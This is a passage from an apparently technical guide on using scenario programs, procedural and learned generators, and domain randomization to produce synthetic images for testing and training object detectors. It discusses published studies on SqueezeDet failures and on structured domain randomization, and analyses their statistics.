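Conditions on the whole scene take more work. BlenderProc's `sample_poses` function places objects without collisions, one at a time. If an object collides with something, the function redraws it and leaves the earlier ones in place. Scenic discards the whole scene instead, and the two methods can produce the same types of scene at different frequencies. Suppose a van is equally likely to be in a narrow street or a wide one, and a random position for a bicycle is free of collisions 20% of the time in the narrow street and 80% in the wide one. The narrow street appears in half the finished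 scenes if the program redraws only the bicycle, but in 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8), or 20%, if it redraws everything. Neither result is wrong, but an author who moves a scenario from one tool to the other should expect the data to change.

Redrawing one object at a time can also get stuck, because the objects already placed may leave no room for the next one.

Automatic labels save a lot of work, but the author still has to choose what they mean. Replicator offers "tight" boxes around an object's visible pixels and "loose" boxes around the whole object, including hidden parts. If the van hides exactly the left half of the pedestrian, the tight box has half the area of the loose one. Detection tests often compare two boxes by their intersection over union, the area they share divided by the total area they cover. For these two boxes it is 0.5, a common pass mark. If the labels use loose boxes, a detector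 that correctly outlines the visible half could therefore pass or fail because of a rounding error.

### Procedural and grammar-based generators

A program that samples from a library of ten van models can only produce those ten vans. Procedural generators avoid this limit by building objects from randomised rules. Infinigen, which Raistrick and colleagues introduced in 2023, generates plants, animals, terrain and weather in Blender without a collection of finished models. It suits teams worried that a detector will memorise particular shapes.

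Many procedural generators use a grammar, a set of rules that replace a general term with more specific ones. A street might become a road with ten parking spaces, and each space might become a car, a van or an empty gap. Vin and colleagues note that rules and grammars give some control but make it difficult to enforce requirements on the generated data as a whole. For example, an author might want exactly one van in the street. If each of the ten spaces independently contains a van with probability 0.1, this happens with probability

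10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 39%

About 35% of the streets have no van, and the rest have two or more. The author can write separate rules for streets that still need a van and streets that already have one, but every further condition adds more rules. In Scenic, a single requirement can count the vans.

The version for interiors, Infinigen Indoors (2024), solves this differently, with its own constraint language. An author can require that chairs stand at a table, that shelves stand against a wall, or that a room contains a certain number of lamps, and can add preferences, such as plenty of free floor space. A solver then rearranges the room step by step to satisfy the constraints as well as possible. It uses simulated annealing, which always accepts improvements and sometimes accepts a worse arrangement, with probability

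exp(−Δ/T)

Here Δ is how much worse the new arrangement is, and T is a "temperature" that the solver gradually lowers. Accepting some bad moves early helps the solver escape arrangements that no single small change can improve.

The solver can produce a crowded room that rejection sampling might never find. However, how often each finished room appears depends not only on the constraints but also on the starting arrangement, the available moves and the cooling speed. A user who wants a lamp behind a sofa in exactly 10% of the images can't tell from the program whether that will happen. This may not matter much for training data, but it makes the images a poor basis for estimating a failure rate.

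### Learned generators

Learned generators can reproduce details that nobody has modelled, such as dirt on a road, reflections in a shop window or the noise of a cheap camera. They also don't need an artist to build each town, since a text prompt or a rough layout may be enough.

Vin and colleagues compared Scenic with earlier neural-network generators, including generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce images that another can't distinguish from real ones. They concluded that such generators lack the specificity and control of a programming language. Newer systems accept much more detailed instructions. MagicDrive (2023) generates street images from three-dimensional boxes, a road map and a text description. Wayve's GAIA-2 (2025) generates driving video from several cameras and lets the user specify the weather and the positions of other road users. The objection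 about control is therefore weaker now, but these networks can still fail to follow the instructions.

A simulator produces the label and the image from the same data, whereas a learned generator's label is only what the user asked for. Suppose a team requests 1,000 images of a pedestrian half hidden by a parked van, and the network leaves the pedestrian out of 50 of them. A detector that finds 98% of the 950 pedestrians in the images will report 931, so the team will measure a recall of 93.1%. The team could then spend weeks looking for a fault that the detector doesn't have. The risk is probably highest for partly hidden objects, because an image without the pedestrian is still a plausible picture of a parked van.

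A team can also combine the two approaches. A scenario program sets the geometry, a simulator renders depth and segmentation images, and a video model such as NVIDIA's Cosmos-Transfer turns these into realistic footage. The program's distribution over positions stays the same, and the labels remain correct as long as the video model preserves the outlines. The team would still need to check a random sample of the results by hand.

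### Connecting a new simulator

If no existing tool supports a team's simulator, the team can write its own simulator library and interface layer for Scenic.

Afzal, Le Goues and Timperley (2021), in *GzScenic*, describe an interface for Gazebo, a popular simulator for robots of all kinds. Everyone who uses CARLA needs cars and roads, so one library can serve them all. Gazebo's users may need tractors, drones or warehouse shelves, and no single library could include everything. GzScenic therefore generates a library for each project:

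1. **List the models.** The user names each model in a YAML file and gives its source, such as Gazebo's public collection or a local folder. Robots and waypoints (points that the robot should visit) get a separate type, because they belong to the robot's task and not to the scenery.
2. **Measure them.** GzScenic reads the shapes that Gazebo uses to detect collisions and calculates a rectangle around each model. It supports five of the nine kinds of shape. Only 12 of the 283 models supplied with Gazebo use an unsupported kind.
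3. **Decide which sizes can change.** Scenic may shrink a model to half its size or enlarge it to twice its size if the model consists of one simple shape, such as a box. Tables and traffic lights keep their size because they have several parts. The user can override this rule.
4. **Draw a scene.** Scenic runs the user's program with the generated classes.
5. **Write the output.** GzScenic starts with an empty world, adds each object, and saves the result in Gazebo's format. It saves the positions of the robot and waypoints in a separate file, which the user's own test software has to turn into a task.

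Afzal and colleagues' example is an 8 m × 8 m room furnished with tables, a bookshelf and a lamp for Fetch, a robot that picks up objects and puts them down elsewhere.

GzScenic produces only static scenes, because moving agents would need a direct connection between Scenic and Gazebo and models of each agent's behaviour. It also inherited the two-dimensional geometry of earlier Scenic versions, which treat a hoop as a solid square and will not place anything inside it. To put a cube on a table, the user has to allow the two to collide and set the cube's height by hand. Version 3 of Scenic handles both cases, but GzScenic's published example would need changes to run in that version, because it omits the required word `new`.

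GzScenic takes its lighting from the empty world file, so all scenes built from one file have the same light unless the user changes it separately. To generate perception data showing the van at dusk and at noon, the user would need two world files or extra code.

### Which projects are active in 2026

A scenario program can outlast the software that runs it, so signs of upkeep matter:

- **Scenic** had a release in May 2026. Chang and colleagues also use it this year with MetaDrive, a driving simulator that is missing from the list on Scenic's own simulator page.
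- **OpenSCENARIO DSL** reached version 2.2.0 on 19 March 2026, two years after ASAM released version 2.1.0. ASAM describes its whole family of simulation standards as being in "maintenance mode", although it still collects requests for changes and accepts new participants. Large additions, such as built-in distributions, may therefore take a long time.
- **OpenSCENARIO XML** also appears active, since the example in ASAM's documentation is for version 1.4 and has a date in June 2026.
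- **GeoScenario2**, an open XML language for traffic scenarios based on OpenStreetMap, has documentation that was last updated on 30 March 2026, according to WISE Lab's *GeoScenario2*.

The randomization libraries and Infinigen each depend on Blender, Unity or Omniverse, and an update to that software can break a working script. Before choosing one, a team should check which version of the renderer it supports as well as the date of its latest release. The team should also keep a copy of the library and that version of the renderer with its data set.

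### Needs and tools

| Need | Tool to try first | What the team still has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| A defined probability for every kind of scene | Scenic | Realistic frequencies |
| Conditions on the geometry of the whole scene, including visibility | Scenic 3 | A measurement of how much of an object is visible |
| Manoeuvres with a specified outcome, coverage measurement, exchange with suppliers | OpenSCENARIO DSL | Distribution functions, and a tool that supports the features it needs |
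| Exactly repeatable manoeuvres | OpenSCENARIO XML | A separate test specification |
| Control of materials, light and label formats | BlenderProc or Replicator | Rules for placing objects sensibly |
| Videos of colliding or falling objects with motion labels | Kubric | Roads and traffic behaviour, for driving scenes |
| Endless variety of natural objects or furnished rooms | Infinigen | Counts of how often important conditions occur |
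| Images that look like real camera footage | A learned generator guided by a simulator | Checks that the images match their labels |
| Scenes for a robot in Gazebo | GzScenic, or a new interface modelled on it | Changes for Scenic 3, and control of the light |

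## Testing a detector under chosen conditions and tracing a failure

A team can keep test sets for different conditions comparable by deriving them all from one generic program that leaves those conditions random. The team copies the program for each condition and changes only the lines that set that condition.

Fremont and colleagues gave an early demonstration with SqueezeDet, a neural network from 2017 that detects objects for self-driving cars. They wrote four generic programs for Grand Theft Auto V, with one to four cars besides the ego. In current notation, the program for two cars reads:

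```
wiggle = Range(-10 deg, 10 deg)
ego = new EgoCar with roadDeviation wiggle
new Car visible, with roadDeviation resample(wiggle)
new Car visible, with roadDeviation resample(wiggle)
```

The cars can be anywhere on the road and face within 10 degrees of the direction of traffic. The time of day is chosen uniformly from the full 24 hours, and the weather follows the library's default distribution. The researchers generated 1,000 images from each program and trained the network on all 4,000. Another 50 images from each program made up a generic test set of 200.

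For the test in bad conditions, they added two lines at the top of each program:

```
param weather = 'RAIN'
param time = 0 * 60
```

The time is in minutes after midnight. A matching set of programs fixed the conditions at noon and sunny. The same trained network then produced these scores:

| Test set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Sunny noon | 85.7% | 94.3% |
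| Rainy midnight | 72.8% | 92.8% |

### Reading the scores

Precision fell by 12.9 points between sunny noon and rainy midnight, while recall fell by only 1.5. If each test set had 200 images with 500 cars in total, and the scores were pooled over all the images, the network would miss about 28 cars and report about 79 false boxes at sunny noon. At rainy midnight, it would miss about 36 cars and report about 173 false boxes.

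The extra boxes were probably duplicates or detections of things that weren't cars. A box that fits a car badly also counts as false, but it usually leaves the car undetected, so many such boxes would have lowered recall too.

These counts are approximate because Fremont and colleagues calculated precision for each image and then averaged over the test set, which can give a different result from pooling all the boxes. For example, if one of three boxes is correct in one image and all four are correct in another, the average precision is (1/3 + 1)/2 = 67%, while the pooled precision is 5/7 = 71%.

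With either method, precision is a share of the detections, not of the images, so a precision of 50% on 150 images doesn't mean that the detector got 75 images right. If each image contains one car, and the detector detects it correctly but adds one false box, precision is 50% and no image is entirely right. Precision averaged over the images is also 50% if a quarter of them have only the correct box and the rest have the correct box and two false ones.

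The number of images still matters for judging whether a difference could be due to chance. If precision varies from image to image with a standard deviation s, the difference between two independent test sets of n images each has a standard error of

s × √(2/n)

Fremont and colleagues give no standard deviation for these tests. If it was 30 points, the difference between two sets of 200 would have a standard error of 3 points. The drop at rainy midnight is more than four times that, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 2.6-point difference between the generic set and sunny noon could easily be due to chance.

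Detecting smaller effects takes much larger test sets. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d at the usual 5% significance level, a team needs about 16 × s²/d² images per condition, where s is the standard deviation of the per-image scores. If s is 30 points, that is 144 images for a difference of 10 points and 576 for a difference of 5. Counting cars or boxes instead of images would make the results look more certain than they are, because cars in the same image share light, weather and background.

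The test also can't separate the effects of rain and darkness, since both changed together. Two more test sets, one at noon in rain and one at midnight under clear skies, would show how much each contributes.

A low score does not show why a detector failed. Fremont and colleagues suggest that the training set had too few rainy nights. This is plausible, since only about 333 of the 4,000 training images would fall within an hour of midnight, and about 24 of those would be labelled as rain if all 14 weather types were equally likely. But rainy nights may also be harder for any detector. Retraining on a set of the same size with more rainy nights would help distinguish the two explanations.

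### Rendering the same scene in different weather

Separate test sets for each weather condition also differ in their random streets and cars, which adds noise to the comparison. A team can remove this noise by rendering every scene once in each condition and comparing the pairs. If the scores of paired images have a correlation of 0.7, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 576 × (1 − 0.7) = 173 scenes instead of 576.

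In *Beyond Clear Skies*, Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch (2026) use this design for images of drones in cities. They took 15 recorded flight sequences from an existing synthetic data set and rendered them again in the Unreal game engine, with three seasonal versions and weather that included rain, fog and snow. Most conditions had light and heavy forms. The drone, camera and buildings were in the same places in every version, so researchers can directly compare a detector's scores on the foggy and clear versions of an image. The full set has 55,187 images.

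Even with matched scenes, the "rain" condition changes several things at once. Lenhard and colleagues also dimmed the sunlight, made the colours cooler and thickened the clouds, and they adjusted the brightness and reflectance of the raindrops for each sequence. A drop in the score therefore measures the combined effect of all these changes.

Their detectors range from YOLOv5 to YOLOv11, a widely used family, so their study is one of the closest current counterparts to the SqueezeDet tests. Adding the new images to the training data reduced both missed drones and false alarms. However, they used recorded flight paths instead of writing a scenario program.

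Few published studies seem to apply scenario programs to detectors of this generation. Chang and colleagues note that Scenic can be used to evaluate perception as well as whole driving systems, but their own 2026 benchmark concerns driving. The SqueezeDet results therefore show how the method works, but the size of the drop may be quite different for a current network.

### One car detected as three

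Fremont and colleagues next investigated one failure of the network they had trained on the generic images. The image showed one car from behind, at a slight angle, and the network detected three cars. Recall was 100%, since it had detected the real car, but precision was 33.3%.

Because the image came from a scenario program, the researchers knew every value behind it and could write a program that reproduced it exactly. In current notation:

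```
param time = 12 * 60
param weather = 'EXTRASUNNY'
ego = new EgoCar at (-628.7878, -540.6067),
    facing -359.1691 deg
new Car at (-625.4444, -530.7654), facing 8.2872 deg,
    with model CarModel.models['DOMINATOR'],
    with color CarColor.byteToReal([187, 162, 157])
```

The coordinates put the car about 10.4 m from the ego. The researchers then wrote nine variants that let some features vary and held others fixed, and generated 150 images from each:

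| Variant | What varied | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model and colour | 80.3% |
| 2 | Background | 50.5% |
| 3 | Small changes in position and orientation | 62.8% |
| 4 | Position, but staying close | 53.1% |
| 5 | Any position, same apparent angle | 58.9% |
| 6 | Any position and angle | 67.5% |
| 7 | Background, model and colour | 61.3% |
| 8 | Position, but staying close, same apparent angle | 52.4% |
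| 9 | Model, with the car staying close | 58.6% |

Recall stayed between 98.6% and 100%, so the network almost always found the car. The variants differ in how many false boxes the network added.

From variants 1 to 3, Fremont and colleagues concluded that the car's model and colour mattered most and the background least. They wrote the other six variants to check this and to look for further causes. In the end they named the car's model, its closeness to the camera and the viewing angle as the causes.

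### What the nine variants can establish

A comparison is easiest to interpret when two variants differ in one feature. The researchers relied mainly on four pairs:

| Feature that differs | Variants | Precision | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and colour, with any background | 2 and 7 | 50.5% → 61.3% | 10.8 points |
| Viewing angle, at any position | 5 and 6 | 58.9% → 67.5% | 8.6 points |
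| Closeness, at the same angle | 8 and 5 | 52.4% → 58.9% | 6.5 points |
| Model, for close cars | 4 and 9 | 53.1% → 58.6% | 5.5 points |

With the same assumed standard deviation of 30 points, a difference between two sets of 150 images has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The evidence is therefore fairly strong for model and colour together, reasonable for the viewing angle and weak for the other two pairs. Fremont and colleagues took the 6.5-point difference as confirmation that closeness matters and the 5.5-point difference as a sign that the model matters little for close cars, but a gap of one point hardly supports such different conclusions.

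Some of the comparisons also mix several causes:

- **Model and colour.** Variants 1 and 7 change both. A variant with a random colour and a fixed model would separate them.
- **Closeness.** Letting the car move further away makes it smaller in the picture, but it may also put the car in a different part of the picture and against a different background.
- **Small changes in position.** Variant 3 uses a bare `mutate` statement, which moves the ego as well as the other car. According to the text of the journal article, it also added noise to the colour.

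The conclusion about the background is the least secure. Variants 1 and 7 both vary the model and colour, and differ only in whether the background also varies. Precision was 80.3% with the original background and 61.3% with random ones. This 19-point gap is larger than any in the table above, so the background clearly mattered for other cars, even if changing it did little for the original one.

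The researchers chose the original image because the network had failed on it, so almost any change was likely to raise the network's score. This alone might explain the increase from 33.3% to 50.5% in variant 2. A fairer baseline is a set of images in which only irrelevant details change.

In *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation*, Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2024) arrange two cars in 1,200 different scenes and use a learned generator to fill in the surroundings. For each scene, they generate nine images from different random seeds and take the median score, so that one odd image can't make a scene count as a systematic error. In one example, a small YOLOv5 network gives a partly hidden car a 32% probability of being a car. When the other car hides slightly more of it, the probability drops to 0%.

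Testing many variants also produces false leads. Nine variants allow 36 pairwise comparisons, and if none of the features had any effect, about 36 × 0.05 = 1.8 of them would still look significant at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest one, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. For all 36, a difference would have to exceed about 11 points. For only the four pairs in the table, the threshold is about 8.7 points. Model and colour exceed it, and the viewing angle falls just short. A team can also use the first round to choose a suspected feature and then generate several hundred new images to test it alone.

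### Retraining on the suspected cause

Retraining the detector is a separate test of the diagnosis. If close cars cause the false boxes, adding more images of close cars to the training set should lead to fewer false boxes.

Fremont and colleagues restricted their generic one-car program to cars near the camera. They left the car model random, partly to keep the network from memorising one car. They replaced 400 of the one-car images in the training set, or 10% of the whole set, with the resulting images and trained the network again. Another version used only close cars at a shallow viewing angle.

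As a baseline, they filled the same 400 places with altered copies of the failing image. This is classical augmentation, which here meant cropping 10 to 20% from each side, flipping half of the copies and blurring them by varying amounts. To distinguish small differences, they enlarged the generic test set to 400 images:

| Replacement images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None (original training set) | 82.9% | 92.7% |
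| Altered copies of the failing image | 78.7% | 92.1% |
| Close cars | 87.4% | 91.6% |
| Close cars at a shallow angle | 84.0% | 92.1% |

Images of close cars raised precision by 4.5 points and lowered recall by 1.1. If the test set had 1,000 cars and the scores were pooled, that would be about 59 fewer false boxes and 11 more missed cars. Whether this is an improvement depends on the use, because braking for a false detection annoys passengers, while missing a car can cause a collision.

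The result supports closeness as a cause, although the nine variants gave only weak evidence for it. It gives less support for the viewing angle. Fremont and colleagues suspect that the network overfitted to the narrow range of angles.

They also attribute the poor result with altered copies to overfitting, since all 400 were versions of one picture. The comparison therefore shows that broadening a failure into a scenario worked better than making altered copies of it, but not that scenario programs beat augmentation in general, because a team would normally augment many different images.

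The main weakness is that the results don't show how much scores vary between training runs. Training a network involves random choices, so two runs on the same data can give different scores. In the same article's experiment with overlapping cars, which averaged eight runs, the precision figures have margins of 2.3 to 6.1 points. A gain of 4.5 points could partly be luck if it comes from a single run. Training five or more networks on each version of the data would show whether the gain exceeds the variation between runs, but it would take more computing time.

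### Extracting failure rules automatically

Writing nine variants by hand takes some insight into what might have gone wrong. Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019), in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging*, automate this step:

1. A Scenic program generates scenes, and the game renders them.
2. The software marks each image as correct or incorrect, according to the detector's result.
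3. It records the scene's features, such as the time, the weather, and each car's model, colour and position.
4. A learning algorithm looks for rules that link the features to the marks.
5. The researchers add the best rule to the original program as a constraint.
6. The narrower program generates 500 new images, which show how often the detector now fails.

For step 4, Kim and colleagues tried two methods. A decision tree, also used for the runway monitor, gives rules for the whole set of scenes. The "anchors" method starts from one scene and looks for a few conditions that are enough to predict the result for similar scenes.

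They again used SqueezeDet, now trained on 10,000 images from the game, and wrote four scenarios. Each scenario supplied 950 images for learning the rules and 950 for testing them. These were the best rules for failures:

| Scenario | Failures, original program | Failures with the rule | Main conditions in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car crosses a traffic island | 34.7% | 87.2% | Car within 8.84 m, one particular model |
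| One car hides another at a junction | 27.7% | 44.9% | Car within 11.3 m, after 7:30, any weather except "neutral" |
| Three cars merge, with the sun ahead | 38.3% | 83.4% | Before 8:00, "neutral" weather, limits on one car's heading and another's colour |
| One car cuts in, another crosses the centre line | 10.4% | 57.3% | Three particular models, narrow ranges of colour |

Rules that predict success also worked. In the traffic-island scenario, requiring the other car to be more than about 11 m away raised the share of correct images from 65.3% to 89.4%. Closeness was thus again a cause of failure, this time in a differently trained network. But the two networks had the same design, so detectors with other designs may not share the weakness.

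The researchers also used the network's internal activity to find rules. This gave the best rule for success in all four scenarios, but in three of them the best rule for failure came from the scene features alone.

A rule can have a high failure rate without accounting for most of the detector's failures. The rule for the last scenario requires three particular models and three ranges of colour. With 14 equally likely models and uniform colours, only about one scene in 180,000 from the original program would satisfy it. Kim and colleagues report that the rule covers 87% of the feature space, which is hard to reconcile with this arithmetic. They also found that the failure rules had very low recall on the test images, in some cases zero, meaning that the rules missed most of the failures. Such a rule is useful for producing hard images but is a poor guide to where the detector usually fails.

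The definition of a failure matters as well. Kim and colleagues mark an image as correct if its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, exceeds 0.8:

F1 = 2 × true detections / (2 × true detections + false detections + missed cars)

If an image has one car and the detector adds one false box, the score is 2/3, and the image counts as a failure. If an image has four cars and the detector misses one, the score is 6/7, or 0.86, and the image counts as correct. In the last scenario, the detector could therefore miss the car that is cutting in and still pass. To test safety, the team should check directly whether the detector found that car.

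The camera had a fixed position and direction in each scenario, and all the distributions were uniform. The success rule for the traffic island is written as "x coordinate ≥ −198.1", which corresponds to a distance of 11 m only from that camera position.

Other methods start from real images. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (Fahmy, 2022) uses a genetic algorithm to find simulator settings that produce images similar to real ones on which a network failed. It then learns rules over those settings and generates more images for retraining. Retraining raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points for networks that monitor the inside of a car.

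A team without a simulator can still look for patterns of failure. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) describes an algorithm that uses a large pretrained model to label existing images with properties from the ODD, then searches for combinations of properties on which the tested network performs badly. Inaccurate labels can make the results misleading, and rare combinations may have too few images. A scenario program avoids both problems because it specifies the properties of each scene and can generate more images of rare combinations.

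### Faults that come from the simulator

The rule for the junction scenario improved the failure rate the least, and Kim and colleagues suspect that pedestrians in Grand Theft Auto V were the reason. The game sometimes put them close to the camera, although the program contained none, and the detector often mistook them for cars. The researchers could neither remove the pedestrians nor record their positions, so the rules could link these failures only to the time, the weather or the cars.

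Some apparent detector errors, unlike mistaking a pedestrian for a car, can be caused by missing labels. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic data set for driving in fog, encountered this problem in CARLA, which treats the parked cars built into its maps as scenery, so they appear in the images but not in the labels. If a street has three labelled cars and two of these parked ones, a detector that finds all five gets a precision of 3/5, or 60%. Training on such images would also teach a network to ignore parked cars. *FogDrive* therefore removed the built-in parked cars before recording each scenario.

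Labels can be wrong in other ways. *Improve bounding box in Carla Simulator* (2025) presents a filter for CARLA's bounding boxes, and detectors trained on the filtered data were more accurate.

Some visual effects depend on a combination of scene settings. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) gives the example of a network that estimates head position from images in which a shadow changes how the nose looks. The shadow depends on the direction and strength of the light and the angle of the head. A rule about only one of these would miss the cause, although an engineer might see it immediately in the images.

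Before changing the detector, a team should look at perhaps 50 of the false positives in a poorly scoring test set. If many of them contain an unlabeled car, the team needs to correct the labels and recalculate the scores. If they contain objects that the program didn't create, the team can try to turn those objects off, or at least record them as a feature.

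## Composing a training set with domain randomization and targeted scenes

A team that trains a detector on generated images has to decide which scenes to generate and how many of each kind. Training time usually limits the size of the set, so each extra image of one kind replaces an image of another kind. Four strategies are common, and a team can switch between them by changing a few lines of one scenario program. The examples below start from the generic two-car program for SqueezeDet and replace only its last line, which places the second car. The variable `c` is the first car, and `wiggle` is the random angle of up to 10 degrees between a car and the direction of traffic.

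The first strategy, domain randomization, varies almost everything, including things that never vary in reality. If the training images differ enough from one another, the real world should look to the network like one more variation. For the second car, the last line becomes:

```
new Car visible, facing Range(0, 360) deg,
    with regionContainedIn everywhere
```

The car can now be on a lawn, facing a wall. Full domain randomization would also give the road and buildings random textures. Grand Theft Auto V doesn't support that, so a team would need one of the randomization libraries.

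Structured domain randomization also varies lighting, colours and positions, but it keeps the rules that connect objects to their surroundings. A detector can then learn that cars appear on roads, which helps when a car covers only a few pixels. The generic program already works this way.

The third strategy fits the distribution to real data, so that the network trains on the kinds of scenes it will meet in service. If the team has measured the gaps between cars in real traffic, it can write:

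```
new Car following roadDirection from c
        for TruncatedNormal(18, 8, 6, 30),
    facing resample(wiggle) relative to roadDirection
```

The fourth strategy over-represents scenes that the team knows to be hard. Real frequencies may be a poor guide here, because a network can need many more examples of a partly hidden car than ordinary traffic would supply. In this version, the second car stands behind the first:

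```
leftRight = Uniform(1.0, -1.0) * Range(1.25, 2.75)
new Car beyond c by (leftRight, Range(4, 10)),
    with roadDeviation resample(wiggle)
```

The team would mix images from this program with images from the generic one.

### Randomizing almost everything

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks to locate a simple object, such as a cone or a cube, on a table in front of a robot. For every training image, they randomized all surface textures, the lights, the positions of the objects, and up to ten "distractors", which the network had to ignore. The textures were plain colours, gradients and checker patterns, and the images were not meant to look realistic. They varied the camera's position only within a 10 × 5 × 10 cm box around its approximate real position.

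The researchers tested the networks on 480 webcam images of a real table, 60 for each of eight objects. The average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images. A robot then used two of the networks to pick up objects and succeeded in 38 of 40 attempts.

They also removed parts of the randomization one at a time. Without distractors in training, the error on real images with distractors rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm. Keeping the camera fixed raised the error for an object alone on the table from 1.3 to 2.0 cm, while leaving out image noise made almost no difference. Accuracy fell sharply with fewer than 1,000 different texture combinations.

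This task was easier than finding cars in a street, because each network looked for one object of known shape and size on a table of fixed height. *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data* (2018) extended the method to detecting cars. It reported performance comparable to that of more labour-intensive data sets, and proposed adding scene structure, such as parked cars, as a next step.

### Keeping the structure of a street

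Prakash, Boochoon and colleagues (2018), in *Structured Domain Randomization*, took that step. Their generator first picks one of about 20 road types r, such as a four-lane suburban road with a pavement. It then draws global settings g (the curve of the road, the sun, the camera angle), a set of parallel strips cᵢ such as lanes and pavements, and objects oⱼ for each strip. The probability of a scene is

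p(r) × p(g | r) × ∏ p(cᵢ | g) × ∏ p(oⱼ | c)

where c in the last factor is the strip on which the object stands. Plain domain randomization lacks this last dependence, so a car is as likely to appear in the sky as in a lane.

The researchers trained Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, on several synthetic data sets and tested it on 7,500 real images from KITTI, a driving benchmark recorded in Karlsruhe. The scores are average precision (AP), which summarises precision across recall levels. A predicted box counted as correct if its intersection over union with the true box was at least 0.7. The "hard" score covers small and heavily hidden cars as well as the easier ones.

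| Training data | Images | Easy | Moderate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 25,000 | 56.7 | 38.8 | 24.0 |
| Virtual KITTI, a synthetic copy of KITTI scenes | 21,000 | 70.3 | 53.6 | 39.9 |
| Sim 200k, from Grand Theft Auto V | 200,000 | 68.0 | 52.6 | 42.1 |
| Structured domain randomization | 25,000 | 77.3 | 65.6 | 52.2 |

More images did not make up for the missing structure. On a subset of KITTI, training on 1,000 structured images gave a score of 43.7 at the hard difficulty level, while training on 100,000 unstructured ones gave 25.6. Scores stopped improving at around 10,000 structured images and around 50,000 unstructured ones.

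Placement can't explain the whole difference, because the unstructured images also had random photographs as textures and backgrounds. In a separate test, Prakash and colleagues found that removing random colour saturation did more harm than any other single change, including removing the context. Variety of roads seems to have mattered less than they suggest. Training on urban scenes alone gave 51.9, against 52.5 for the full mixture, and they don't report how much results varied between training runs.

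How the structured set compares with real data depends on where the real data came from. On the same subset, the structured set's hard score of 52.5 was far below the 88.8 from 6,000 real KITTI images, but above the 45.6 from 70,000 real images in BDD100K, another driving data set. Training first on the structured images and then on real KITTI images always beat training on the same KITTI images alone, most clearly when there were few KITTI images.

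### Fitting the scenes to real images

Someone still had to choose the ranges for those 20 road types by hand. Kar, Prakash and colleagues (2019) automated part of this work in *Meta-Sim*. They distinguish the appearance gap between synthetic and real images, such as different textures, from the content gap, such as too few cars or high-rise buildings. A generator tuned to Karlsruhe has a large content gap in Tokyo, even if its textures look realistic.

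Their method starts from a hand-written grammar and improves it in a loop:

1. The grammar produces a scene with its objects and their attributes, such as positions and directions.
2. A neural network changes the attributes but leaves the list of objects alone.
3. A renderer draws the scene.
4. A second, pretrained network converts synthetic and real images into numerical features, and the software measures how far apart the two sets of features are.
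5. The first network adjusts its changes to reduce that distance.

The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy. With a function k that is large when two images have similar features,

MMD² = average k(synthetic, synthetic) + average k(real, real) − 2 × average k(synthetic, real)

The distance between the generated and real distributions is zero when they match, and measuring it requires no labels on the real images. If the team also has a small set of labelled images, the method can train a detector on the generated data and use its score on that set as a second target. That set then can't serve as an independent test, because the generator has adapted to it.

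A follow-up, *Meta-Sim2* (2020), also learns which objects a scene contains and how many. The hard score on KITTI was 62.2 with the hand-written distribution, 65.8 with learned attributes and 66.2 with learned structure too. Training on real KITTI images gave 84.5, so learning closed about 18% of the gap. Even this improvement is uncertain, because each detector continued from the previous one and so had more training. These scores require an overlap of only 0.5, so they aren't comparable with those in the earlier table.

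*Meta-Sim2* fits its generator by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the generated distribution q to the real distribution p, which is the average of log(q/p) over generated images. This objective penalises a generator only slightly for leaving out rare scenes, and it discourages over-representing them. Suppose one kind of scene makes up 1% of real images. A generator that never produces it, but otherwise matches the real data, has a divergence of ln(1/0.99), or about 0.010. If another kind makes up 0.01% of real images and the generator raises its share to 1%, the divergence is about 0.036, more than three times as large. A team that cares about a rare case therefore has to add it separately.

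### Randomized data for current detectors

Recent work still uses domain randomization, usually with some real data or some adjustment to the target images. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) describes domain randomization as a particularly aggressive form of diversification and cites studies in which adding a small number of real images to a synthetic set brought substantial gains. A possible reason is that a network trained only on synthetic images learns to recognise rendering artefacts, and the real images correct this.

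*The Impact of Synthetic Data on Object Detection Model Performance* (2025) contrasts training on a mixture of synthetic and real images with "bridged transfer", in which the network trains on the synthetic images first and then on the real ones. It cites earlier research that found bridged transfer more accurate, which is consistent with the KITTI results of Prakash and colleagues.

Purely synthetic training can still work for a narrow task. *Synthetic-to-Real Object Detection using YOLOv11 and Domain Randomization Strategies* (2025) describes a detector trained without real images to find one object, a soup can. More complex backgrounds and carefully tuned image alterations helped most. The developers chose those settings partly by looking at predictions on real images, so real data influenced the result. *Sim-to-Real Fruit Detection Using Synthetic Data* (2026) avoids one version of this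 problem by fixing all randomization ranges before generating its sets of 1,000 and 5,000 images.

Backgrounds may deserve more attention. According to a survey cited in *The Power of Light* (2026), most research on domain randomization for detectors focuses on foreground objects. No study seems to have directly compared all four strategies on a current detector, so the large advantage structured scenes had in 2018 may have shrunk or grown since.

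### The overlapping-cars experiment

Fremont and colleagues tested the fourth strategy with the program that places one car behind another, generating 250 images for training and 200 for testing. The program doesn't guarantee that the cars overlap in the image. If both cars are 2 m wide, the first is 10 m from the camera, and we ignore their length, the first car hides between 0% and about 88% of the second.

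Their ordinary images came from *Driving in the Matrix*, the project behind Sim 200k. Its developers let the game's own software drive around at random and took screenshots at intervals. Fremont and colleagues trained SqueezeDet on 5,000 of these images, then replaced 250 of them, or 5%, with overlapping-car images and trained it again. They repeated this eight times with different random selections of the Matrix images:

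| Test set | Measure | Matrix images only | With 5% overlapping cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping cars | Precision | 62.8 ± 6.1 | 68.9 ± 3.2 |
| Overlapping cars | Recall | 65.7 ± 4.0 | 67.3 ± 2.4 |
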